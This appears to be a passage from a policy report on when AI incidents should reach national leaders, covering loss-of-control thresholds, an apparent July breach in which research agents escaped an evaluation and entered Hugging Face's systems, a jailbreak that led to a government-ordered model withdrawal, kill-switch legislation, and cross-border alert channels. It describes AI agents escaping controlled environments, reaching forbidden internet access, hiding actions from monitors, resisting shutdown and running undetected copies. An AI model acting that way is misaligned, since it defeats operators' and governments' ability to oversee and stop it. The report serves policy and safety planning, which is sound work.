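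A single threshold can't suit both attacks. Six million dollars of damage at one company looks like a matter for its insurers, and an official who called it a national emergency would usually be wrong. No one can reliably measure a doubling time from the first few hours. Real attacks also run out of easy targets, so the formula overestimates the damage over longer periods. But it still explains why a fast attack can stay at Level 2 until a meeting would be too late to help much.

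### Thresholds for loss of control

The problem is harder when humans may be losing control of the AI. Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2025, found "no clear thresholds" for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate a risk. Governments and developers had no common list of warning signs, and there was no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. The researchers recommended a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, company escalation plans that staff regularly rehearse, and protected channels for employees who want to raise an alarm. They also asked governments to consider making reports mandatory.

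The gap was still open more than a year later. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks each operator to set its own severity scores for control incidents and lists such scores among the areas for future work. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still grade the same event differently. Companies also have an obvious incentive to set a high threshold for rating an incident as severe.

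Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a common vocabulary. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). This produced three degrees of loss of control:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
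- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The last of these is no use as a trigger, so the practical boundary is between deviation and bounded loss of control. Apollo takes that boundary from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a federal study of the worst hazards facing the country, which included earthquakes and floods only if they caused at least $100 million in direct losses. The July breach would almost certainly count as a deviation, which seems right given the damage it did.

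If this boundary were used as an alarm, it would rarely go off by mistake but often go off late, for the reason in the calculation above. Outsiders can see damage on that scale, so officials would depend less on the company for information. Apollo presents the taxonomy as approximate, so it would be unfair to fault it for not working as an alarm. Its second measure, persistence, is more promising for that use because responders can ask early on whether they can still stop what is happening.

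Apollo also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, access and resources that a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. Officials could brief leaders when a system enters that state, before anything has gone wrong. But the state is hard to recognise. Apollo itself thinks the science of measuring capabilities is too immature to support systematic rules.

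*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, arguing that the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response if necessary.

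This could give very early warning. If a case included the claim that agents under test couldn't reach the internet, the first escape would break that claim, even if no one was hurt. It would also produce a lot of minor reports, because a detailed case contains many claims and small faults will weaken some of them. The company both writes the claims and discovers the events, so a vague case would produce few alarms. The case also comes before deployment, so the proposal might not have applied to most of the July agents, which ran on an unreleased model.

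Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to act on models' capabilities by requiring frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Leaders could use these lines to identify which models to worry about, but a model that crosses one may not cause harm until months later, if ever.

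| Trigger | False alarms | Late alarms | Dependence on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 on the US scale | Few | Likely in a fast attack | High while the harm is inside the company |
| Apollo's boundary for bounded loss of control | Very few | Very likely | Lower, since others can see the damage |
| A weakened national security case | Many | Few, if the company monitors well | Very high |
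| The operator's own severity score | Up to the company | Up to the company | Almost total |
| A dangerous-capability threshold | Many, if treated as emergencies | Few, if tests are thorough | High unless outsiders run the tests |

A better early trigger may be whether the operator can still contain the incident. Officials could ask whether an agent has acted outside the operator's systems, whether the operator can list every running copy of the model, and whether the operator still trusts its monitors. One bad answer would be enough to alert a national duty officer, whatever the damage so far. This test would have set off an alert at OpenAI in late May, when a team saw forbidden internet access, more than six weeks before the breach.

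False alarms would be frequent but probably manageable at that level. TechRadar's contributor counted about one disclosed case a week that reached an outside party between July and October. The real number would be higher, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. A duty officer could handle a few such calls a week, but a president couldn't. The test still depends on the company being honest and on the team that sees the first sign reporting it.

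### Two filters

The company decides what to report to agencies, and the agencies decide what to pass on to national leaders. Both have good reasons to hold things back, since reports of every odd log entry would overwhelm the FBI and briefings on every stolen password would overwhelm the President. But a company may also withhold a report to avoid embarrassment or a delay to its next model, and an agency may do so to protect an investigation, or its own reputation if it missed an earlier warning.

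When warnings must pass through several people or offices in a row, many can be lost even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose an early warning has to pass an on-call engineer, the company's leadership, an agency and the White House staff, and each recognises its importance 80% of the time. Only about 41% of serious warnings would reach the President. A second, independent route with the same success rate would raise that to about 65%. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and intelligence services can all provide such a route, as long as they don't get their information from the same people.

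The second filter can also fail because officials assess technical severity and miss political significance. Services Australia's low rating of the Medicare breach was fair on technical grounds, yet the prime minister took the matter up in public. A technical rating doesn't capture the political significance of a foreign company's AI entering a government health system, so someone with political judgement needs to see more than the rating.

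Trump created the Force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and its officials will also advise him on whether an incident is serious enough to slow a leading company down. Even if they judge honestly, they may favour an interpretation that lets work continue. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, without holding them back. Those aims can conflict when a company admits that it doesn't know where its model is running.

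### Automatic triggers or judgement

The main argument for automatic triggers is speed, since AI agents can act faster than human responders and the chain of American committees is slow. An automatic rule also protects junior officials from blame for waking a minister over a false alarm, so they are less likely to hesitate next time. And a fixed rule leaves a company less room to argue that its case is special.

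People who prefer judgement to rules can point out that most of these incidents are unprecedented. A rule written after July might have covered stolen credentials but missed the visa applications. Companies would also learn to describe events so that they fell just short of the trigger. Escalating too soon can also do harm, especially if a president accuses a foreign state based on a first report.

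When real emergencies are rare, even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agencies hear of 1,000 AI incidents a year and two of them warrant calling the President. A trigger that catches 95% of real emergencies and goes off wrongly for 2% of other incidents would produce about 22 calls a year, roughly 20 of them mistaken. If experienced officials decided instead, and made almost no false calls but caught only 60% of real emergencies, the President could trust nearly every call, but the officials would fail to alert him to at least one emergency in most years.

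Automatic rules and human judgment suit different steps. Alerting a duty officer, the three lead agencies and the Cyber Response Group has few downsides, so it can happen automatically as soon as an operator can't show that it has contained its agents. A person needs to weigh the particular case when deciding whether to bring in the President, accuse a government or announce an emergency. Officials could still be allowed to stop an automatic alert from going higher, provided they record who stopped it and why.

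That record would matter most for the alarms that officials wrongly dismiss. Under PPD-41, the chair of the Cyber Response Group orders a review whenever a coordination group dissolves, with a report due within 30 days. If no group formed, PPD-41 does not require this review. Checking a sample of the incidents that stopped at Level 2 each year would show how often the graders were wrong.

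## Government power to order a shutdown

During an attack on AI infrastructure, a president or minister can ask the company to shut down its systems, but needs legal authority to order it. The United States has no law written for that purpose, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from every customer within hours, although no attack was known to be under way. Members of Congress have since proposed a power designed for emergencies. Australia, the European Union and Britain have broader laws that might cover some emergencies.

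### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

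*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

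The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. The binding order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and more than four and a half hours after the order.

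Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The published accounts describe calls among a few senior officials and don't mention the Cyber Response Group or the other committees that normally handle a cyber emergency. Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users the administration had approved, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

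### How a rule about foreigners became a general shutdown

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use the models, including people living in the United States and the company's own staff. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night and pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

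The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department can act quickly this way because it doesn't have to consult the public first.

It is doubtful that the law allowed this use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. A customer who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or source code, so the company may not have exported anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers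 might count as controlled technology. But he adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export rules to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing rules did not cover it.

The public evidence was also thin. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its comparison needs an independent check. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to the report. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the published accounts give no results. Unless those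 tests found something worse, Amazon's discovery justified urgent questions and perhaps a brief pause, but hardly a worldwide withdrawal.

The shutdown lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, rejected the company's first fixes. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

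Besides a repair, the government got Anthropic's agreement to work with officials on the release of future models and to report malicious activity. The agreement is recorded in Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, as quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

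An export order would have been little use against the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. Such an order restricts who may receive or use a technology, but those agents were running inside OpenAI's own research systems, and American staff could have kept them running without violating the order. The order could even have slowed the response, since Rozenshtein warns that such controls may bar the foreign researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

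### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to remain able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The text on Lieu's website is a draft dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), so the introduced version may differ in places.

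The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must operate such a system, offer it to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually. The department could issue an order after finding that one of four things had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
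- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

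Only the second trigger requires deaths or damage, so officials could often act before anyone was hurt. The fourth is very broad, because an agent that books the wrong flight could count as pursuing an unintended goal. But if foreign spies were copying a model's weights in an ordinary cyberattack and the model was behaving normally, none of the triggers would clearly apply. The incident must also have already occurred. The draft mentions a "credible risk" only where it describes the tools that companies might have to build.

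The secretary would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order, and the President would have no formal role. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is also the Director of National Intelligence, so the Force would hear of any order beforehand.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. Companies would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler tools, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. But it would not have to require them, and without them the only measure available to officials might be too drastic.

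The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had finished, which CISA would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it, which seems a serious omission after the three weeks of negotiation in June.

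Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not ignore the larger fine for long. A company that earns $50 billion a year would lose about 15% of its daily revenue to the same fine, and might pay it to keep a profitable model running. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

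Another clause could weaken the bill in an emergency. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a missing record, but the clause could also excuse a shutdown mechanism that fails during an attack. Congress should exclude emergency orders from that clause.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At least 11 members, including two Republicans, had joined Lieu by early October, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January; otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

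### The July breach as a test of the bill

Lawyers could dispute whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach. The bill applies to companies that offer the technology to outsiders, but the breach began inside an evaluation, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. That model probably falls outside the bill. The few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, are more likely to be covered.

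The testing exclusion is harder to interpret. Anadolu Agency treats the breach as a warning that prompted the bill, not necessarily as an event that would have activated it. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test. The government could answer that a test takes place in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. The government's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could avoid an order whenever its agents escaped during a test. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion when a system leaves its authorised environment.

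Even with that change, an order would have come too late for Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out a week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the government is supposed to order a stop during the incident.

An order might have helped inside OpenAI, which overlooked one running version of the research model when it shut down the rest. But if Homeland Security had ordered a shutdown on 21 July, OpenAI might have wrongly confirmed, in good faith, that it had complied. CISA's inspectors could have asked for a list of every copy, though a standing duty to keep such a list would have been better. Under the bill as drafted, neither would clearly apply to an unreleased model.

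A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would fill some of these gaps. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The power would cover development as well as released products, and officials could use it before any harm occurred. But they would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and few would have said that about the July breach. The bill also faces a separate dispute over whether federal rules should replace state rules.

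### The case for the bill and the case against

Lieu argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Moran wants development to continue but thinks people must remain able to control what they build. Under their proposal, the company would keep control of the shutdown mechanism, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers.

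Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes that the power is needed or would be useful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to deal with an intrusion. He expects companies to do only what the federal standard requires and stop competing on safety. American rules would also not bind Chinese developers, who could gain ground while US companies complied.

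Thierer mainly worries about abuse. He considers a government off switch for any information technology extremely dangerous, and cites the First Amendment right to free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears.

He is right about speed, but an order could still matter when a company refuses to act or wants to restart too soon. A minimum standard could make companies complacent, though it is hard to see why requiring a working off switch would make them compete less on safety. Reason also describes the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but Lieu's office had the draft ready eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

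The events of June support Thierer's warning about abuse. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the order came, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated it. Yet the government carried out that shutdown without a kill switch law, using a confidential letter that gave no detailed reasons. Under Lieu's bill, officials would have to find that a defined incident had occurred and explain themselves to Congress, and the company would have a clear route to court. These safeguards would be worth having, but the bill would leave the export rules in place, so an official who could not meet its conditions might still send another letter. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a fair and transparent process set out in law.

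### Who must agree in other countries

Australia has the most detailed rules on who may intervene. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the home affairs minister authorise directions to a company when an incident puts the country's stability, defence or national security at serious risk and no other regulatory system offers a practical response. Before officials can order the company to act, the minister must also conclude that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. As a last resort, if the prime minister and the defence minister both agree, the minister can let the Australian Signals Directorate intervene directly, for example by disconnecting a computer.

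The Australian law protects critical infrastructure in Australia, such as important data storage and processing, so it could help when an intruder, human or otherwise, is inside an Australian data centre. But it gives the minister no power over a cluster in the United States, even if the agents attacking Australia are running there.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce its risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission doesn't need approval from national governments to make the request, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The procedure suits a dangerous product better than a live attack, because the Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the company. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI's research model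 would probably not have been covered.

Britain has no shutdown law specifically for AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the country's network security rules to large data centres and let a minister give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. In a more serious emergency, ministers can already make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though these lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. The act is general enough to cover an AI disaster, but officials would have to draft the regulations during the crisis.

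| Power | Who decides | Who else is involved | Main limit in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | The President, in June 2026 | Restricts who uses a model, not whether it runs |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Must consult Commerce and the intelligence director | Excludes structured testing |
| Australian direction | Home affairs minister | Must normally consult the company | Covers only assets in Australia |
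| Australian intervention | Home affairs minister | Prime minister and defence minister must agree | Last resort, for cyber incidents |
| EU request to restrict or recall | European Commission | No approval from national governments | Exempts research before release |
| British emergency regulations | Ministers | Parliament must approve within seven days | Rules have to be written in the crisis |

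Australia sensibly requires more agreement for more intrusive measures. One minister can act quickly when the company will do the work, but two more must share responsibility for the decision before the state intervenes directly in the company's machines. The American bill would have the same official decide everything from a brief slowdown to a complete shutdown.

### What an order cannot do

In June, officials told Anthropic to act, and Anthropic's staff disabled the models. Without the staff's help, the officials would have needed to know where the models were running, which accounts controlled them and which other services would fail if the models were disabled. CISA, with its reduced staff, would struggle to learn this during an attack. Even Australia's signals directorate, which has full legal authority to enter a system, would probably need the operator's engineers to explain it.

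An order to the company also won't help if it has lost control of its own systems. If an attacker has replaced the administrators' passwords and disabled the remote shutdown, the chief executive could agree to the order and still be unable to stop any jobs. Officials would then need the data centre owner or cloud provider, which can isolate or switch off the machines from outside. Fable was available through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic, so officials could have many people to call. Lieu's bill would not clearly cover a data centre owner that only rents out space and power.

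Officials can reduce these problems by asking each large developer in advance for the names of two or three engineers who can carry out a shutdown at any hour, and for a list of outside companies that host its models. An emergency order should let those engineers keep the access they need, whatever their nationality. It should also state what the company must show before it can restart.

Like a lockdown, a shutdown order doesn't stop copies of a model held elsewhere. An American order to the developer of an open model, for example, would stop only the copies that the developer runs.

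### When the operator's shutdown fails

If an AI system is running beyond its operator's reach, the government could act on the networks, computers and power it depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, sets out how a response might escalate and sorts the measures by severity. It covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

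The mildest class of measures includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes splitting up a national network, or closing data centres to deny the AI computing power. In the most extreme class, governments cut off electricity or halt industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher also separates deliberate resistance from accidents. If many trading agents drive one another into a spiral, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough, because the problem ends once they stop interacting. Stock exchanges already pause trading when prices fall too fast. An AI trying to escape would adapt to each measure, so officials would have to plan several steps ahead. They would also have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, because dormant copies on scattered machines could restart the incident.

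Splitting a network could contain an attack without stopping everything, if engineers knew where to divide it. But it would also cut hospitals off from suppliers and responders off from each other. Switching off the local grid might black out the surrounding town while the processors kept running, because most large data centres have batteries and generators. Ordering the data centre's operator to shut off both the mains and the generators would do far less harm, provided somebody there could do it.

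RAND has studied still more drastic options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

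None of the three options looks reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which summarises the study. A nuclear detonation could provoke retaliation from a country that mistook it for an attack. Interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between networks could break up the internet, but 112.ua reports that the many cables and spare routes could make a full disconnection practically impossible. A specialised AI might do less damage, but its makers would have to be sure they could control it when they had just lost control of another system.

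A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose that a measure causes damage D, that an uncontrolled AI would cause harm H, and that the measure has a probability e of preventing that harm. If officials think the threat is real with probability p, the measure is worthwhile when:

p > D/(e·H)

Suppose splitting the national network would cost $200 billion and the AI would cause $1 trillion of harm. If the split has a 50% chance of working, officials should be at least 40% sure that the threat is real before ordering it. If it has only a 15% chance, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so they should not order it even if they are certain. Money is a poor measure of deaths, such as those in hospitals without power, but counting deaths caused by the split would raise the required certainty, while counting deaths caused by the AI would lower it.

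Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately beforehand. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although a government would need both before it cut off a city's electricity. His advice on preparation is easier to follow. Backup power for hospitals, medicine stockpiles, and food supplies that don't depend on computer networks would reduce the damage from a shutdown. In the example, halving that damage would let officials act when they were 20% sure instead of 40%. The same preparations would also help in a storm or an ordinary power failure, so a government could have reason to pay for them even if it doesn't expect a rogue AI.

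## Telling other governments

An attack on AI infrastructure can involve several countries from its first minutes. Suppose an American company's AI agents, running on rented servers in Ireland, break into a hospital network in India. Indian officials can see the damage, Irish officials may be able to reach the servers, and only the American company can stop the model. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no regulator sees the whole incident, that the authority that detects it may have no power to act, and that harm can spread faster than governments can confer.

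The Indian responders would also have to consider whether a hostile state was behind the intrusion, since stray agents and state hackers both use stolen logins and rented servers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes a more dangerous case, in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

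### Criteria for involving other countries

Whoever assesses an incident works in order through the eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues compared with Californian and EU law, and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means mobilising other governments, and is meant only for incidents that one country can't handle alone. *Alert* means sharing information or offering help. The third outcome is no action.

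| Criterion | Test | If the test is met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | AI played a part, even if confidence in this is low | Continue; otherwise drop the case |
| 2. Scope | No field is excluded | Continue |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; or a developer that can't confirm it is able to stop its system | Escalate |
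| 4. Pattern | A related incident within about 30 days (shared technical component), 60 days (similar use) or 90 days (similar behaviour in different models) | Assess the incidents together |
| 5. Severity | Harm in any recognised category, such as privacy or infrastructure, at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Confirmed harm in two or more countries, or harm still spreading across borders | Escalate in the first case; in the second, escalate if containment needs foreign action or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
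| 7. Permanent damage | Irreversible harm in one country with consequences for others | Escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Narrowly avoided harm at level 4 or 5, from a fault that could affect other developers or countries | Alert |

Governments could change the threshold values to suit their own tolerance for risk and keep the same sequence of questions.

Much of this follows the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). A national office asks whether an event is serious, is unusual, might spread abroad, or might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Countries must report smallpox and three other diseases without going through these questions, much as the third criterion requires no assessment of harm. They must also report an event before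 confirming its cause, and the first criterion similarly doesn't require confirmation of AI's role.

The AI proposal has no equivalent of the WHO. Gomez and colleagues leave open which institution would receive an escalation and what powers it would have.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado test their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the three was the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, which they thought would otherwise rank as the most severe case in the set. They attribute this result to a military exclusion and describe their second criterion as a filter for cases such as military use, but that criterion excludes nothing. The contradiction matters here because a government is especially likely to mistake an accident for an attack when a military system is involved.

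### One real case and one invented case

In January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, and gave access to agents' accounts with financial permissions. The researchers' report of the flaw limited the exposure to a few hours.

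Suppose an American developer finds that its agents, running on rented servers in Singapore, are inside the network of a Chinese power company. The electricity is still on, but the developer has stopped only some of the agents and can't list the rest.

The severity grades and the final result for Moltbook come from Gomez and colleagues. The other answers are a plausible reading of their criteria.

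| Criterion | Moltbook | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | AI agents' accounts were exposed, though through an ordinary database fault | Yes, with high confidence |
| 2. Scope | Included | Included |
| 3. Immediate triggers | None | The developer can't confirm that it can stop the agents: **escalate** |
| 4. Pattern | No related incident assumed | Not needed |
| 5. Severity | Level 2 or 3 | Not needed |
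| 6. Spread | Contained | Not needed |
| 7. Permanent damage | The platform can replace the tokens | Not needed |
| 8. Near miss | Could have reached level 4 or 5, and other platforms may have the same fault: **alert** | Not needed |

If the developer had stopped every agent, but a program the agents had planted in Singapore was still spreading into China, the assessment would continue. With no related incident and no severe damage, criteria 4 and 5 would not trigger escalation. Criterion 6 would, because someone in Singapore would have to remove the program.

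Grouping incidents can also change the result. On its own, the Medicare breach would probably have led to at most an alert. But it happened 23 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in both cases agents entered someone else's system while pursuing a task. If reading a government agency's internal files counts as harm, the two incidents together harmed organisations in two countries, which is enough to escalate. For weeks, however, only OpenAI had the records needed to connect them.

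### The US–China incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements of a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text says "SI" and promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "AI" and "in November". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement didn't use it.

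The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which communication line officials would use if an agent entered a military network.

The quoted announcements don't define "incident" or identify who would use the channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". A duty officer who has to settle those questions during an attack will lose time the channel is supposed to save.

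In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a US-China alert channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development on 12 November and would cover incidents involving each country's own models.

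Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December and could settle the missing details then, though new American limits on chip exports could distract them.

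### The record of an older hotline

The best-known precedent is the line set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, which gave translators time and left a record. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. An AI channel would similarly let one government explain an alarming event before another misreads it.

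The line didn't ensure that either side would believe the other. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter rejected this as false. A line also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

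Johnson knew where his aircraft were and what he had ordered them to do. But a government calling about a company's agents may not know how many are running or what they will do next, so it can't promise that the intrusion is over.

### Speaking before attribution is firm

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it, can take weeks. A government that thinks it is under attack may decide how to respond within hours. Warning other governments early could prevent a mistaken reprisal.

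The warning also has a drawback, because it reveals to a rival that a leading laboratory has lost control of its agents, and perhaps where copies of a valuable model are running. Countries that report outbreaks face a similar problem. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days.

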